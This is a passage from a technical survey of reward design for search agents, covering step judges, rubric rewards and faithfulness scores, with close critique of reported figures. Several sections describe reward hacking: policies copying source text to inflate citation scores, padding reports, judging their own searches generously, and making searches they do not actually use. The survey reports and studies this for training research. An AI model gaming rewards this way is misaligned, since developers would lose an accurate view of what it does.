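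Bamboogle has 125 questions, so the score from a single evaluation must be a multiple of 0.008, but none of SLATE's Bamboogle scores is. Averaging several evaluations would explain this, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

Across all seven question sets, SLATE averaged 0.461 at 7 billion parameters, compared with 0.431 for Search-R1. At 3 billion, it averaged 0.396, compared with 0.303, but the smaller Search-R1 model is a weak baseline that barely improved on RAG for multi-step questions. Increasing the number of alternatives from one to three raised the 7-billion-parameter average on the multi-step sets from 0.373 to 0.393. Five alternatives gave 0.401 and seven gave 0.399.

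### A critic that reads the finished rollout

In Zhang, Huang and colleagues' method, a frozen language model, the critic, judges the searches only after the rollout ends. It receives the question, the reference answer and the whole rollout, including everything the searches returned. It writes an analysis and then marks each search 1 for good or 0 for bad. According to its instructions, a search is good if it contributes to the answer or provides partly useful information, and bad if it is redundant, misleading or badly worded.

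In one example, the question was where the 2015 Pacific Games took place. The policy's first search returned a passage naming Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea. The policy then searched for the city and nation of "Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea", which the first passage had already supplied. The final answer was correct, and the critic gave the first search a 1 and the second a 0.

The algorithm divides each mark by the total for the rollout and mixes the result with the ordinary GRPO advantage:

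advantage of search t = 0.25 × (mark_t / sum of marks) + 0.75 × A_i

A_i comes from exact match plus a small reward for correct formatting. If the Pacific Games rollout were the only success among five well-formatted rollouts, A_i would be 2. The useful search would have an advantage of 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75 and the redundant one 1.5. Training would still strongly reinforce the redundant search, because the outcome has much more weight than the critic.

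In a failed rollout from the same group, A_i is −0.5. If the critic marks one of its two searches as good, that search has an advantage of −0.125 and the other has −0.375. If all five rollouts are correctly formatted but fail, A_i is zero, so the good search gets 0.25 and the other gets zero.

Dividing by the sum of the marks prevents the policy from increasing its reward by running more searches. Oddly, it also gives two necessary searches 0.5 each before weighting, while one useful search alongside four useless ones gets the full 1.

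### How much the critic helps

The training questions came from HotpotQA. The team compared policies trained without a critic, with a critic the same size as the policy, and with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the critic. The table gives exact match in per cent, averaged over the paper's four multi-step sets.

| Policy | No critic | Critic of the same size | 30B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 31.0 | 34.3 | 36.5 |
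| 7 billion parameters | 35.3 | 38.4 | 37.7 |

The small critic raised the 3-billion-parameter policy's scores by 1.9 to 4.0 points on every question set, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance on one small set. The larger critic's additional gain of 2.3 points is less certain because most of it comes from Bamboogle, where the policy answered eight more questions correctly.

According to the paper's text, a larger critic gives a higher average, but the 7-billion-parameter results contradict this. The reason is again Bamboogle, where the policy answered eight fewer questions correctly with the 30B critic, while scores on the other three sets improved by 0.4 to 1.9 points.

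Some of the critic's benefit may come from longer training. Runs without the critic collapsed after around 400 steps, while runs with it continued to step 800. The team reports each policy at the last step or at the last checkpoint before a collapse, so the comparison partly measures stability, which is useful but isn't evidence that the policy learned which searches were good.

The explanation is also uncertain because the 7-billion-parameter critic's agreement score with people was only 0.54, yet the policy trained with it gained 3.1 points. The critic's term is never negative, so even inaccurate marks slightly favour searches after a failure. The paper doesn't include a run with random marks, which would show how much of the gain depends on the critic's accuracy.

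A same-size critic added little to the training time. At 3 billion parameters, it lengthened each training step from 68.4 to 79.5 seconds. At 7 billion, the step time fell from 114.7 to 110.9 seconds, which the team attributes to fewer redundant searches.

### Taking the reference answer away from the critic

Zhang, Huang and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter policy with a critic that didn't receive the reference answer. The policy averaged 36.6%, compared with 35.3% without a critic and 38.4% with a critic that received the answer. On these figures, the critic without the answer provided about two-fifths of the gain of the critic with it.

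The averages probably understate how well the critic did without the reference. On HotpotQA it did slightly better than the critic with the reference (44.9% against 44.2%), and most of its overall deficit came from seven questions on Bamboogle. On the other three sets together, it kept almost three-quarters of the gain. Removing the reference lowered the agreement scores only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.71 for the 30B critic and from 0.54 to 0.49 for the 7B critic.

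This is encouraging for questions without a known answer, but the test doesn't reproduce that situation. The critic's input included the rest of the rollout, which showed which results the policy later used. Three-quarters of the advantage still depended on exact match with the reference answer. If the critic without the reference answer rated searches that supported a wrong answer as good, the outcome reward could offset the error.

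### Letting the judge redistribute credit but not create it

CriticSearch adds the marks for each step to the outcome reward. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses them only to divide that reward among the steps. Its method, CW-GRPO, has gpt-oss-120B judge, yes or no, whether each search found new and relevant information and whether the reasoning follows from what the policy had already retrieved. A step counts as a contribution only if it passes both tests. The judge doesn't see the reference answer, but training still requires one because the outcome reward is based on exact match.

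For a successful rollout, CW-GRPO divides the outcome advantage among the contributing steps, keeping the average over all search steps unchanged. If the Pacific Games rollout had an outcome advantage of 2, the useful search would get 4 and the redundant one would get 0. CriticSearch would give them 1.75 and 1.5, a much smaller difference.

All searches in a failed rollout get the same negative advantage. Wang, Xi and colleagues argue that the cause of a failure is often impossible to locate. A search may return nothing because the information isn't in the database, and a query that looks redundant may be a sensible check. Treating these searches alike limits the damage from a mistaken judge, which can never reinforce a search in a rollout that gave the wrong answer. But good searches in failed rollouts are still penalized, and groups in which every rollout fails still provide no signal.

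The test set consists of 400 questions that a 72-billion-parameter model had failed to answer. An 8-billion-parameter policy scored 31.4% with CW-GRPO and 29.9% with GRPO, a difference equivalent to six questions. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy scored 22.3% with CW-GRPO, 21.0% with GRPO, and 22.2% with another process-reward method. The paper does not report how much scores varied across training runs.

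In an ablation, a step needed to pass only one of the assessments to count as a contribution. The 8-billion-parameter policy scored 29.2% without the retrieval requirement and 28.6% without the reasoning requirement. Surprisingly, both scores are lower than plain GRPO's. Either crediting the wrong steps is worse than crediting all steps equally, or differences of this size are mostly noise.

The judge agreed with a human annotator on 93 of 97 search steps, much better than CriticSearch's judges did. But the team refined the judge's instructions during calibration and doesn't report a separate test on new steps. All 97 steps also came from successful rollouts. The judge increased training time from 8.8 hours on four GPUs to 11.7 hours on five, which the paper describes as a 33% increase in elapsed time but is a 66% increase in GPU-hours.

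### Using a judge only when every rollout fails

*EviBack* (2026) addresses the groups that CW-GRPO leaves without a signal. In the first eight steps of training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, all eight rollouts failed in 353 of 512 groups. A hand-labelled sample shows that rollouts received the same zero reward for different reasons. An estimated 64.5% of failed rollouts had insufficient or ambiguous evidence, and 18.9% had enough evidence but gave a wrong, partial or unfinished answer. The other 16.7% gave correct answers that exact match rejected.

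If any rollout in a group succeeds, EviBack uses exact match alone. Otherwise a judge, GLM-4.7-Flash, assesses each rollout in two stages. In stage A it reads the question and everything the policy retrieved, without the reference answer, and decides whether the evidence is sufficient, insufficient or ambiguous. Insufficient evidence earns nothing. For the rest, stage B shows the judge the reference answer and has it refine the answer that the evidence supports. The reward is

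r = 0.1 × (evidence not insufficient) + 0.1 × F1(judge's answer, reference)

The F1 part applies only if the policy finished with a properly formatted answer, but it scores the judge's answer rather than the policy's. It therefore rewards the policy for finding evidence that a competent reader could use to answer the question.

Stage B can't overturn a finding of insufficient evidence. When the developers allowed it to, the judge identified only 70% of the cases with insufficient evidence, because the reference answer can appear in a passage that doesn't establish it. For groups without a verified success, the algorithm multiplies the advantages by 0.1 after computing them, so these groups have less influence than groups with one. Shrinking the rewards before computing the advantages would have had almost no effect under GRPO.

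EviBack gives a single score to all the evidence in a rollout, so it doesn't identify which search helped. *EviBack* also reports tests of finer signals, including query quality, redundancy and confidence about when to stop, but none gave stable gains across settings. This contrasts with the positive results for SLATE and CriticSearch, although the paper gives no figures for the failed attempts.

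The improvement in F1 over Search-R1 depended on the size of the policy. The intervals below reflect variation between questions, not between training runs.

| Policy | Gain in F1, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.3 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 4.0 | 3.1 to 5.0 |
| 4 billion parameters | 1.3 | 0.4 to 2.3 |

At 1.7 billion parameters, much of the gain came from the policy producing a properly formed answer more often, in 86% of rollouts, up from 73%. It also searched slightly less. The 4-billion-parameter policy searched more, and its share of duplicate queries rose from 13.7% to 24.8%. A reward for the evidence as a whole does little to discourage duplicate queries, because sufficient evidence remains sufficient when a query is repeated.

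### Step ratings that select training data

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SRR-Judge*, use step ratings for fine-tuning rather than as a reinforcement-learning reward, because reinforcement learning on the live web requires constant paid searches. Their judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, learned to imitate ratings from the larger DeepSeek-V3.1. It rates a step from 1 to 5 for clarity, logic, choice of query and coverage of the question, and can rewrite the step.

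To build training data, the policy proposes five versions of each step and continues with the one the judge rates highest. If none is rated highly enough, the judge rewrites the best one. The team keeps the rollouts that reach the correct answer, fine-tunes the policy on them and repeats the process once. The judge rates each step without seeing the reference answer, but filtering the rollouts requires it.

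The team reports that this training raised accuracy on difficult web-search benchmarks by an average of more than 10 percentage points. The policy also trained on about 5,000 correct rollouts from DeepSeek-V3.1, so the ratings may not account for the whole gain.

In a separate test on 3,736 rollouts, the correlation between a rollout's average rating and the correctness of its answer was 0.479 for the trained judge, the highest of the judges tested. For all of them, ratings of the last step predicted success much better than ratings of the first, partly because the last step usually contains the answer. The gap also suggests that judges are least reliable on early searches, where a mistake can misdirect everything that follows. Zhang, Dong and colleagues note that a perfect correlation isn't possible, since a good search can still return poor results.

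In one of the paper's examples, a plausible correction introduces an error. The question describes an artist who was briefly married to a poet born in September between 1938 and 1941. The agent searched for "poets born September 1938 to 1941", which the judge rated 3. The rewritten query added two helpful details from the question, that the poet wrote in colloquial language and had an engineering degree. But it also limited the birth year to 1938, excluding three of the four possible years.

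### Models that judge their own searches

Running a separate judge takes memory and computation, so Zhang, Huang and colleagues suggest reusing the policy as the critic in future work. Some systems already move the assessment into the model. ReSeek gives the policy a judge action to assess what it has retrieved, and SARL also relies on self-assessment. Search-G1 uses a reward based on representations, the vectors a neural network computes internally, instead of a written verdict.

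If a policy judges its own searches and the verdict is the reward, it can increase its reward by judging more generously. Each update can then change the standard as well as the search behaviour. A frozen judge at least applies the same standard throughout training. A developer could instead reward the policy for judging accurately, but that requires an independent way to check the verdict. For short factual questions, the natural check is the reference answer, so training would again depend on having reference answers.

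Small policies may also be poor judges. Qwen2.5-7B got its agreement score of 0.54 with access to the reference answer and the entire rollout. A policy of that size would have neither if it assessed a search as soon as the results arrived.

### What would remain without a reference answer

The judge-based methods use the reference answer in different places.

| Method | Does the judge see the reference answer? | Other uses of the reference answer |
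|---|---|---|
| SLATE | Only when it scores a final answer | None |
| CriticSearch | Yes, except in one ablation | Exact-match reward |
| CW-GRPO | No | Exact-match reward |
| EviBack | In stage B only | Exact-match reward and F1 |
| SRR-Judge | No | Selection of correct rollouts |

CW-GRPO would stop working on a question with no reference answer because there would be no outcome advantage to divide, even though its judge is never given the reference answer. EviBack could still run stage A, but the reward would have only two levels, so many groups would have tied rewards. CriticSearch could use its uninformed critic, but every rollout with at least one good search would receive the same total credit, whether it investigated thoroughly or made a single lucky query.

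SLATE would keep the most, since its rewards for searches don't use the reference answer. But without r_answer, a final answer could earn at most 1.075, compared with 2 for a well-reasoned search, so the policy would learn to keep searching until it ran out of steps. To prevent this, developers would need another way to score the answer. The four reinforcement-learning papers show that step judgments can supplement a known answer, but none reports a run without a reference-based reward, which would test whether step judgments can replace it.

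## Rubric rewards for long answers without a single right answer

A literature review has no single right answer, but a developer can write a rubric that lists what a good one should contain. Each item is a criterion in plain language with a weight. A judge model checks the review against one criterion at a time, and a program combines the scores into a reward.

The most fully documented example is DR Tulu-8B, which Shao and colleagues (not the team behind *DeepSeekMath*) trained to write long reports with citations. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 example research sessions, mostly from GPT-5, and then used reinforcement learning on about 9,000 open-ended questions. The reinforcement learning never compared a report with a reference answer, but reference answers still influenced it indirectly, because about 4,000 of the questions came with criteria that another team had derived from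 a stronger model's answers.

### Scoring a report one criterion at a time

The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, receives the question, the finished report and a single criterion, with an instruction to ignore everything else about the report. It returns 0, 1 or 2, which the program halves to 0, 0.5 or 1. For a question x, a report y and criteria r_k with weights w_k, the score is

S(x, y) = Σ w_k × judge(r_k, y) / (sum of the positive weights)

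Suppose the task is to write a survey of RAG and the rubric has three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how the retriever and generator work together | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Compares RAG with models that have no retrieval | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Copies passages word for word from its sources | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The contributions add up to 1.5 and the positive weights to 3, so the report scores 0.5. A judge's score of 1 on the third criterion means that the report copies. Without the copying, it would have scored 2.5 / 3 = 0.83. A perfect report scores 1, and one that only copies scores −0.33.

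Partial credit suits GRPO because two mediocre reports usually satisfy different criteria and so get different rewards. However, scoring each report takes one judge call per criterion. DR Tulu's training produced 256 reports per step, so ten criteria per question would require 2,560 calls per step.

### Criteria that change during training

Before training, a program searches the web or a database of papers for each question and gives the top ten results to a language model. The model writes the initial criteria, including at least five that it labels as critical to a good answer. These criteria remain in use throughout training.

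Each time a question is used in training, the policy writes eight reports. GPT-4.1 then reads the question, all eight rollouts with the documents they retrieved, and the current criteria. It writes up to five new criteria, or none if the existing list is good enough. Positive criteria reward strengths that only some of the reports have, or relevant facts that the policy has just discovered. Negative criteria penalise faults. The prompt forbids pairs of opposite criteria, such as rewarding clear explanations and penalising unclear ones, because they would count one quality twice. In the published pseudocode, the new criteria are used immediately to score the same eight rollouts, so a rollout can lose reward under a criterion that was written in response to its own fault.

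Shao and colleagues give copied text as an example of such a fault. A policy can improve its citation score by pasting in sentences from its sources, because a copied sentence always agrees with its source. A negative criterion penalizes copying. The paper doesn't report how often the policy copied or how much the criteria reduced it.

The same mechanism reduced a different fault in a small experiment. The team trained Qwen3-8B, without search tools, on a single request for a survey of RAG. The only initial criterion was that the report mention the first paper to propose RAG. Some reports unexpectedly contained Python code. In the run with changing criteria, the criterion writer added penalties for irrelevant code, and code became rarer than in a run that kept only the initial criterion.

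After scoring, the program deletes any added criterion on which all eight reports got the same score. Such a criterion can't affect which report gets a higher advantage, but scoring it takes eight judge calls. If more than five added criteria remain, the program keeps the five whose scores have the largest standard deviation.

Selecting by spread can keep an ambiguous criterion, because one that the judge scores almost at random also has a large spread. And once the policy stops copying, the criterion against copying has no spread, so the program deletes it. If copying returns, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again. Each question came up only about 14 times in the whole run, which limits how quickly the criteria can change.

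### Why the criterion writer can check what the policy could not

If a fact is missing from both the policy and the judge, the judge can't mark a report down for getting it wrong. DR Tulu therefore gives the criterion writer, GPT-4.1, information that the policy lacked when it wrote each report. For example, seven of the eight surveys might date RAG to 2022, while the eighth rollout found the 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues. The policy wrote each survey separately, so it couldn't compare them. GPT-4.1 receives both the conflicting dates and the passage that settles them, so it can add a criterion that the report should credit the 2020 paper, and the judge then only has to check the text for that statement.

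This only works if the criterion states the fact, because the judge doesn't receive the retrieved documents. If the criterion only required the report to "discuss the origin of RAG", an invented origin could pass. Shao and colleagues found that 22% of closed-book criteria, which a model writes from memory, specified what the report should say, compared with 56% of the initial search-based criteria and 52% of those added during training. A model with web access rated the accuracy of these specific criteria at 0.94 for the closed-book set, 0.97 for the initial search-based set and 1.00 for those added during training, although claims it couldn't verify did not lower the rating.

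### What reinforcement learning added

The team tested DR Tulu on four benchmarks whose criteria people had written or checked. SQAv2 contains questions about scientific literature, HealthBench covers medicine, ResearchQA covers 75 academic fields, and DeepResearchBench contains general research tasks.

| Stage | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
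| After supervised training | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| 1,000 RL steps, Qwen3-8B as judge | 85.3 | 39.7 | 69.2 | 39.1 | 58.3 |
| 1,000 RL steps, GPT judge | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 | 59.6 |
| Final model, 4,000 RL steps | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |

Reinforcement learning raised the average score by about 11.1 points. The published gain is 11.7 because the first row's average is listed as 53.9, but its four scores average 54.5.

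In the first 1,000 steps, two-thirds of the gain was on SQAv2, where half of the score measures citations. Most of the improvement on the other three benchmarks came later, including 10.6 of the 14.7 points on HealthBench. Short experiments can therefore be misleading about the effects of a rubric reward. The full run took 70 days and about 27,000 GPU-hours, which explains why most of the team's comparisons are short.

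The gains on HealthBench and DeepResearchBench are better evidence than the gain on ResearchQA, because GPT-4.1-mini both judged ResearchQA and supplied the training reward. Average accuracy on three sets of short factual questions also rose, from 58.0% to 61.3%, although the reinforcement learning used only long-form questions.

### Which criteria made the difference

To compare ways of writing criteria, Shao and colleagues trained three versions of a model for 500 steps with fixed criteria. The general version used one criterion for all questions, covering comprehensiveness, thoroughness, accuracy and coherence.

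| Criteria | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Closed-book | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Search-based | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

The search-based criteria produced the best average, but almost all of the gain was on SQAv2. On the other three benchmarks together, the model scored half a point lower than before training. Closed-book and general criteria lowered those scores by more than two points, so the advantage of searching in this test was mainly a smaller drop on those three benchmarks.

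Even the general criterion raised the SQAv2 score by 7.2 points. All three versions trained only on questions about scientific literature, which resemble SQAv2's, and all had an extra reward for citations. Either the similar questions or the citation reward could explain much of the gain that the three versions share.

Letting the criteria change during training raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gain grew over 2,500 steps. That fits the idea that new criteria capture what the policy has recently discovered. But the team doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so a gain of this size could be partly chance.

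The team also trained a version with random rewards, because Qwen models sometimes behave oddly in reinforcement learning. The models trained with either kind of search-based criteria outperformed it. This rules out the possibility that any reward would have worked equally well, but it doesn't show that a rubric is better than other informative rewards.

### Rewards outside the rubric

Three auxiliary rewards accompany the rubric. The first is for correct formatting, and half of it depends on putting the answer between the right tags. The second is for searching, and it counts up to three searches regardless of what they find. The third is for citations that support the report's claims. The formatting reward reached its maximum early and contributed little afterwards.

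To test the citation reward, Shao and colleagues split a run at step 650 and continued one copy with the reward and one without. At step 1,300, the copy without it averaged 61.2 and the copy with it averaged 60.6. They conclude that the rubric drives the gains. But both copies had received the citation reward for the first 650 steps, when it may have helped SQAv2 scores most. In the main run, they had to turn the reward back on for the last 650 steps because citation quality had dropped. The test therefore shows that training can go without the citation reward for a while, but not that it can do so from the start or indefinitely.

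### A weaker judge, and rewards that misled

Shao and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 steps with Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, as both judge and criterion writer. The average score was 58.3, only 1.3 points lower than with the GPT models. They infer that the policy isn't simply learning from a stronger judge.

The scores for each benchmark weaken that inference. With Qwen3-8B as judge, 84% of the gain was on SQAv2, and the other three benchmarks improved by an average of only 0.8 points, versus 2.3 with the GPT models. Qwen3-8B also wrote criteria from the finished reports alone, because the retrieved documents didn't fit in its context, so the smaller gain could come from worse judging or from less information.

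The version that skipped supervised training reached the highest training reward, but it made many more tool calls and scored far lower on the benchmarks than the version that had it. Within a single run, reward and benchmark scores usually rose together, so the reward was a poor guide to report quality mainly for comparing models with different starting points.

The team suggests three explanations. The benchmarks' criteria cover things that the training criteria don't. Most benchmarks also use a different judge, so the policy may have learned GPT-4.1-mini's preferences. Finally, if all eight reports are poor, the judge may separate them by superficial features, which would affect a weaker starting model most. The paper doesn't test which explanation is right.

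### DeepRubric builds the question from the evidence

DR Tulu starts with a question and then works out what a good answer contains. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reverses this order. It argues that a question reveals little about the available evidence, so criteria inferred from it will miss important points.

Their method starts with a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers. DeepSeek-V3.2 divides the topic into up to six narrower questions, retrieves documents for each one, and divides those questions again, down to three levels below the topic. The tree ends in 39 questions on average, each with supporting passages. The model merges about five of these questions into one research question and writes roughly seven grading criteria for it. About 58% of the criteria are factual and come with supporting documents. The rest concern reasoning, such as whether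 the report compares two findings.

The judge here receives each factual criterion along with its supporting evidence, unlike DR Tulu's judge. The rubric makes up half of the total reward. The criteria stay fixed during training, and none has a negative weight. DeepSeek-V3.2's instructions allowed negative weights for misleading claims that a report should avoid, but GPT-5.1 removed them when it checked the data.

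GPT-5.1 revised 91.5% of the examples and discarded 7.9%. The main reason for revision, in 56% of cases, was a mismatch between the question and its criteria, even though building both from the same tree was meant to prevent this. The revisions improved results, and DeepSeek-V3.2's worked about as well as GPT-5.1's. After 75 training steps, the average score was 67.1 with GPT-5.1's revisions, 67.0 with DeepSeek-V3.2's, and 65.6 without any.

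The same test compared the tree with criteria that a model wrote later for the same questions.

| Criteria | SQAv2 | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence tree | 85.1 | 74.2 | 41.9 | 67.1 |
| Evidence tree, no revision | 83.8 | 73.2 | 39.9 | 65.6 |
| Closed-book | 83.2 | 70.4 | 40.7 | 64.8 |
| Search-based | 80.6 | 72.1 | 37.3 | 63.3 |

Here search-based criteria did worse than closed-book ones, the opposite of DR Tulu's result. One possible reason is that the questions combine several topics. A single search may find passages on only one of them, and the criteria would then focus on that topic. Neither paper reports how much results vary between training runs, so it is still unclear which method is better.

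The comparison also favours the tree because the questions were written around its evidence. It shows that a model can't easily recover the intended criteria from the finished question, but not that a tree would produce better criteria for real users' questions, which aren't written from a tree.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the criteria directly. They took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each, such as names and dates, with plausible errors. The original scored higher than the corrupted copy in 93.87% of cases under tree-based criteria and 86.80% under search-based criteria (the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 5.2 to 8.9 points). But a model trained on tree-based criteria had written the reports, so they probably addressed those criteria more fully, which would make corrupted facts more likely to affect the tree-based score.

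DeepRubric's largest claim is that it matches DR Tulu with much less training compute. Its 8-billion-parameter model averaged 68.3 on three benchmarks after 140 steps and 750 GPU-hours, while DR Tulu averaged 68.2 after 1,900 steps and 9,700 GPU-hours. Part of the reduction in GPU-hours came from searching local documents instead of the web. The number of rollouts, a fairer measure, was 6.8 times lower. However, the comparison uses an intermediate version of DR Tulu, and the final version averages 69.8 on the same benchmarks. The comparison also omits HealthBench, where DR Tulu improved most in later training.

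Three people compared reports from DeepRubric and DR Tulu on 30 questions. By majority vote, they preferred DeepRubric's reports 12 times and DR Tulu's 8 times, with 10 ties. DeepRubric led 15 to 7 on factual support, but coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time.

### DR-Rubric researches the criteria first

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing question, as DR Tulu does, but replaces DR Tulu's single initial search with up to ten rounds, in which an agent uses what it finds to choose the next query. The agent's instructions are to collect the facts, competing views and common mistakes that someone grading an answer would need to know. A model then turns the findings into yes-or-no criteria, and the reward is the share of these that a report satisfies.

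All criteria have equal weight, and those about mistakes require the report to avoid them. For example, a report on neural networks should not claim that standard attention takes time proportional to n log n. A report earns credit for each listed mistake it avoids, so if a quarter of the criteria were about mistakes, an empty report could score 0.25, whereas DR Tulu's formula would give it 0.

This difference disappears under GRPO if the rubric is the only reward and DR Tulu's weights are all 1 or −1. Rewarding the absence of a fault instead of penalising its presence adds the same constant to every rollout's score, and dividing by the total number of criteria instead of the number of positive ones only changes the scale. GRPO's normalisation removes the effect of both changes. The choice between the two scoring methods matters when developers add the rubric score to other rewards.

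Mei and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions, changing only the source of the criteria. LocalSearchBench asks about restaurants, shops and other local services.

| Source of criteria | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | LocalSearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.9 | 39.4 | 36.0 |
| Supplied with the training questions | 73.2 | 42.6 | 37.1 |
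| GPT-5, after research | 73.7 | 43.0 | 37.1 |
| Gemini, after research | 71.7 | 41.5 | 40.0 |
| The policy itself, first round | 70.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 |

GPT-5's criteria beat those supplied with the questions by at most half a point. GPT-5's criteria are useful mainly because most questions come without criteria. The comparison doesn't include criteria that GPT-5 wrote without doing research, so it can't show what the research contributed.

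The training set also included 300 questions from ResearchQA, separate from the test questions, which gives these models an advantage over DR Tulu on that benchmark. The team reports scores for DR Tulu of 67.1 on ResearchQA and 35.5 on DeepResearchBench, whereas DR Tulu's own paper reports 75.7 and 45.4. The team replaced live search with a fixed collection of documents, which may account for much of the gap. Scores from the two papers are not comparable.

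Adding criteria to the rubrics did not reliably improve results. Average scores on research tasks for four rubric sizes, from smallest to largest, were 48.7, 45.4, 49.4 and 50.6, although the paper describes this as a steady improvement. On multiple-choice tests of expert knowledge, the smallest rubrics gave the best result.

Mei and colleagues also let the policy research and write the criteria for its own next round of training. This avoids the cost of a stronger model, but errors can build up because each round's criteria come from a policy trained on the previous round's criteria. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 after the second round to 22.7 after the fourth, and the fifth round failed altogether. The share of rewards at 0 or close to 1 had already jumped from 5% to 20% in the third round. The team recommends stopping training when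 this share jumps, a rule it tested on two models.

### What a rubric leaves out

A false statement doesn't lower the reward if no criterion covers it. Even DeepRubric's tree-based criteria missed the errors in 6% of the corrupted reports, each of which contained at least three. A policy can also add paragraphs that might satisfy one more criterion, and the extra text doesn't lower the reward unless a negative criterion penalises padding.

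Adding up separate scores also misses qualities of the report as a whole. For example, two sections can each satisfy a criterion and still contradict each other. On DeepResearchBench, which scores several qualities separately, DR Tulu's reinforcement learning raised depth by 9.2 points and comprehensiveness by 7.9, but readability by only 2.9. DeepRubric's model shows a similar pattern, with gains of 5.8, 7.9 and 2.4. This is what one would expect from a reward that mostly counts the points covered, although readability may also be harder to improve.

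Criteria that are easy to check are not always important. For a question about whether artificial turf causes permanent lung damage, GPT-5's rubric in DR-Rubric gave credit for stating that an adult breathes 40 to 100 litres of air a minute, and more credit for adding the range for children. A report could omit both figures and still answer the question well.

A rubric also can't require a fact that neither the criterion writer nor any rollout has found. Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, for which medical experts had established the key facts. DR Tulu was competitive with systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini at supporting its claims and connecting sources, but those systems included more of the experts' facts.

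## Rewarding answers for using the evidence they retrieve

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used people's preferences between pairs of answers with references to train GPT-3 to browse the web and quote its sources. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) used similar preferences to train GopherCite, which backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page.

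Newer systems mostly replace the human raters with an LLM judge that checks whether the evidence supports the answer. Neither document grades nor exact match can measure this.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Faithfulness is the degree to which the retrieved documents support what an answer states. To score it, a judge model splits the answer into separate claims and checks each one against the cited passages. The score is the share that passes:

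faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the answer

Suppose the policy answers the perfume question with "The singer is Britney Spears, who was born in McComb, Mississippi, and grew up in Kentwood, Louisiana", and cites the fragrance article and a short biography. The article supports the claim about the singer, and the biography supports the one about McComb. If neither passage mentions Kentwood, the third claim is true but unsupported, so the score is 2/3 ≈ 0.67.

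Deleting the Kentwood claim would raise the score to 1, so the measure favours short, cautious answers. It also gives full marks to text copied from a source, which DR Tulu's negative criteria penalise. The response to a short-answer question usually contains just one claim, so its score can only be 0 or 1.

### A supported answer can still be false

If the biography wrongly gave Kentwood as the birthplace, an answer that repeated the error would still be faithful to it. Menick and colleagues measured this gap between support and truth by testing GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers to be plausible and supported by the quotation. When raters assessed the same answers without the quotations, comparing them with lists of correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22.2% to be truthful and informative. The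 underlying model, without quotations, scored 21.2%.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest that they knew these claims were untrue. Menick and colleagues argue that the format encourages such answers. Few web pages state that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow, so the model has little to quote in support of a truthful answer.

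WebGPT did better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA, with 54% of its answers both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues attribute this partly to instructing raters to favour trustworthy sources, whereas GopherCite had no safeguard against unreliable ones. The two systems also had different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. WebGPT still sometimes relied on poor sources. For example, it answered that a person can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

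Nakano and colleagues warn that their training rewards a model for choosing references that raters find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. GopherCite's reward model could not have detected such misrepresentation, because it received only the quotation that the policy had selected, not the rest of the documents.

### When the answer does not depend on the search

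A model may give a true answer with a supporting quotation without having used the quotation to produce the answer. GopherCite, for example, writes its answer first and then picks the quotation. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't ensure that the evidence is why the model made the claim.

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call a form of this problem in reinforcement learning "tool-call hacking". The policy earns high rewards for well-formed searches and correct answers, but its reasoning does not depend on what the searches return. For example, a policy might search for Britney Spears's birthplace, receive her biography and answer "McComb, Mississippi". If it would have given the same answer after receiving an article about tennis, it did not use the biography. A faithfulness score can't detect this, because the biography supports the answer whether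 or not the policy used it.

Ma and colleagues argue that search tools are especially prone to the problem. When a policy uses a calculator or runs code, the output often becomes the answer, so an error is easy to see. A retrieved passage influences the answer only through the policy's reasoning, and a reward for format and correctness doesn't measure that influence.

Agents often ignore good evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined four agents built on large models and counted how often evidence supporting the answer appeared in their reasoning or final answer within three rounds after they retrieved it. The rate ranged from 24.7% for GLM-5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. The agents mostly searched to support their own guesses instead of following leads in the results. These rates may understate real use, because a passage can influence a model without appearing in what it writes.

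### How Proof-of-Use rewards reliance on evidence

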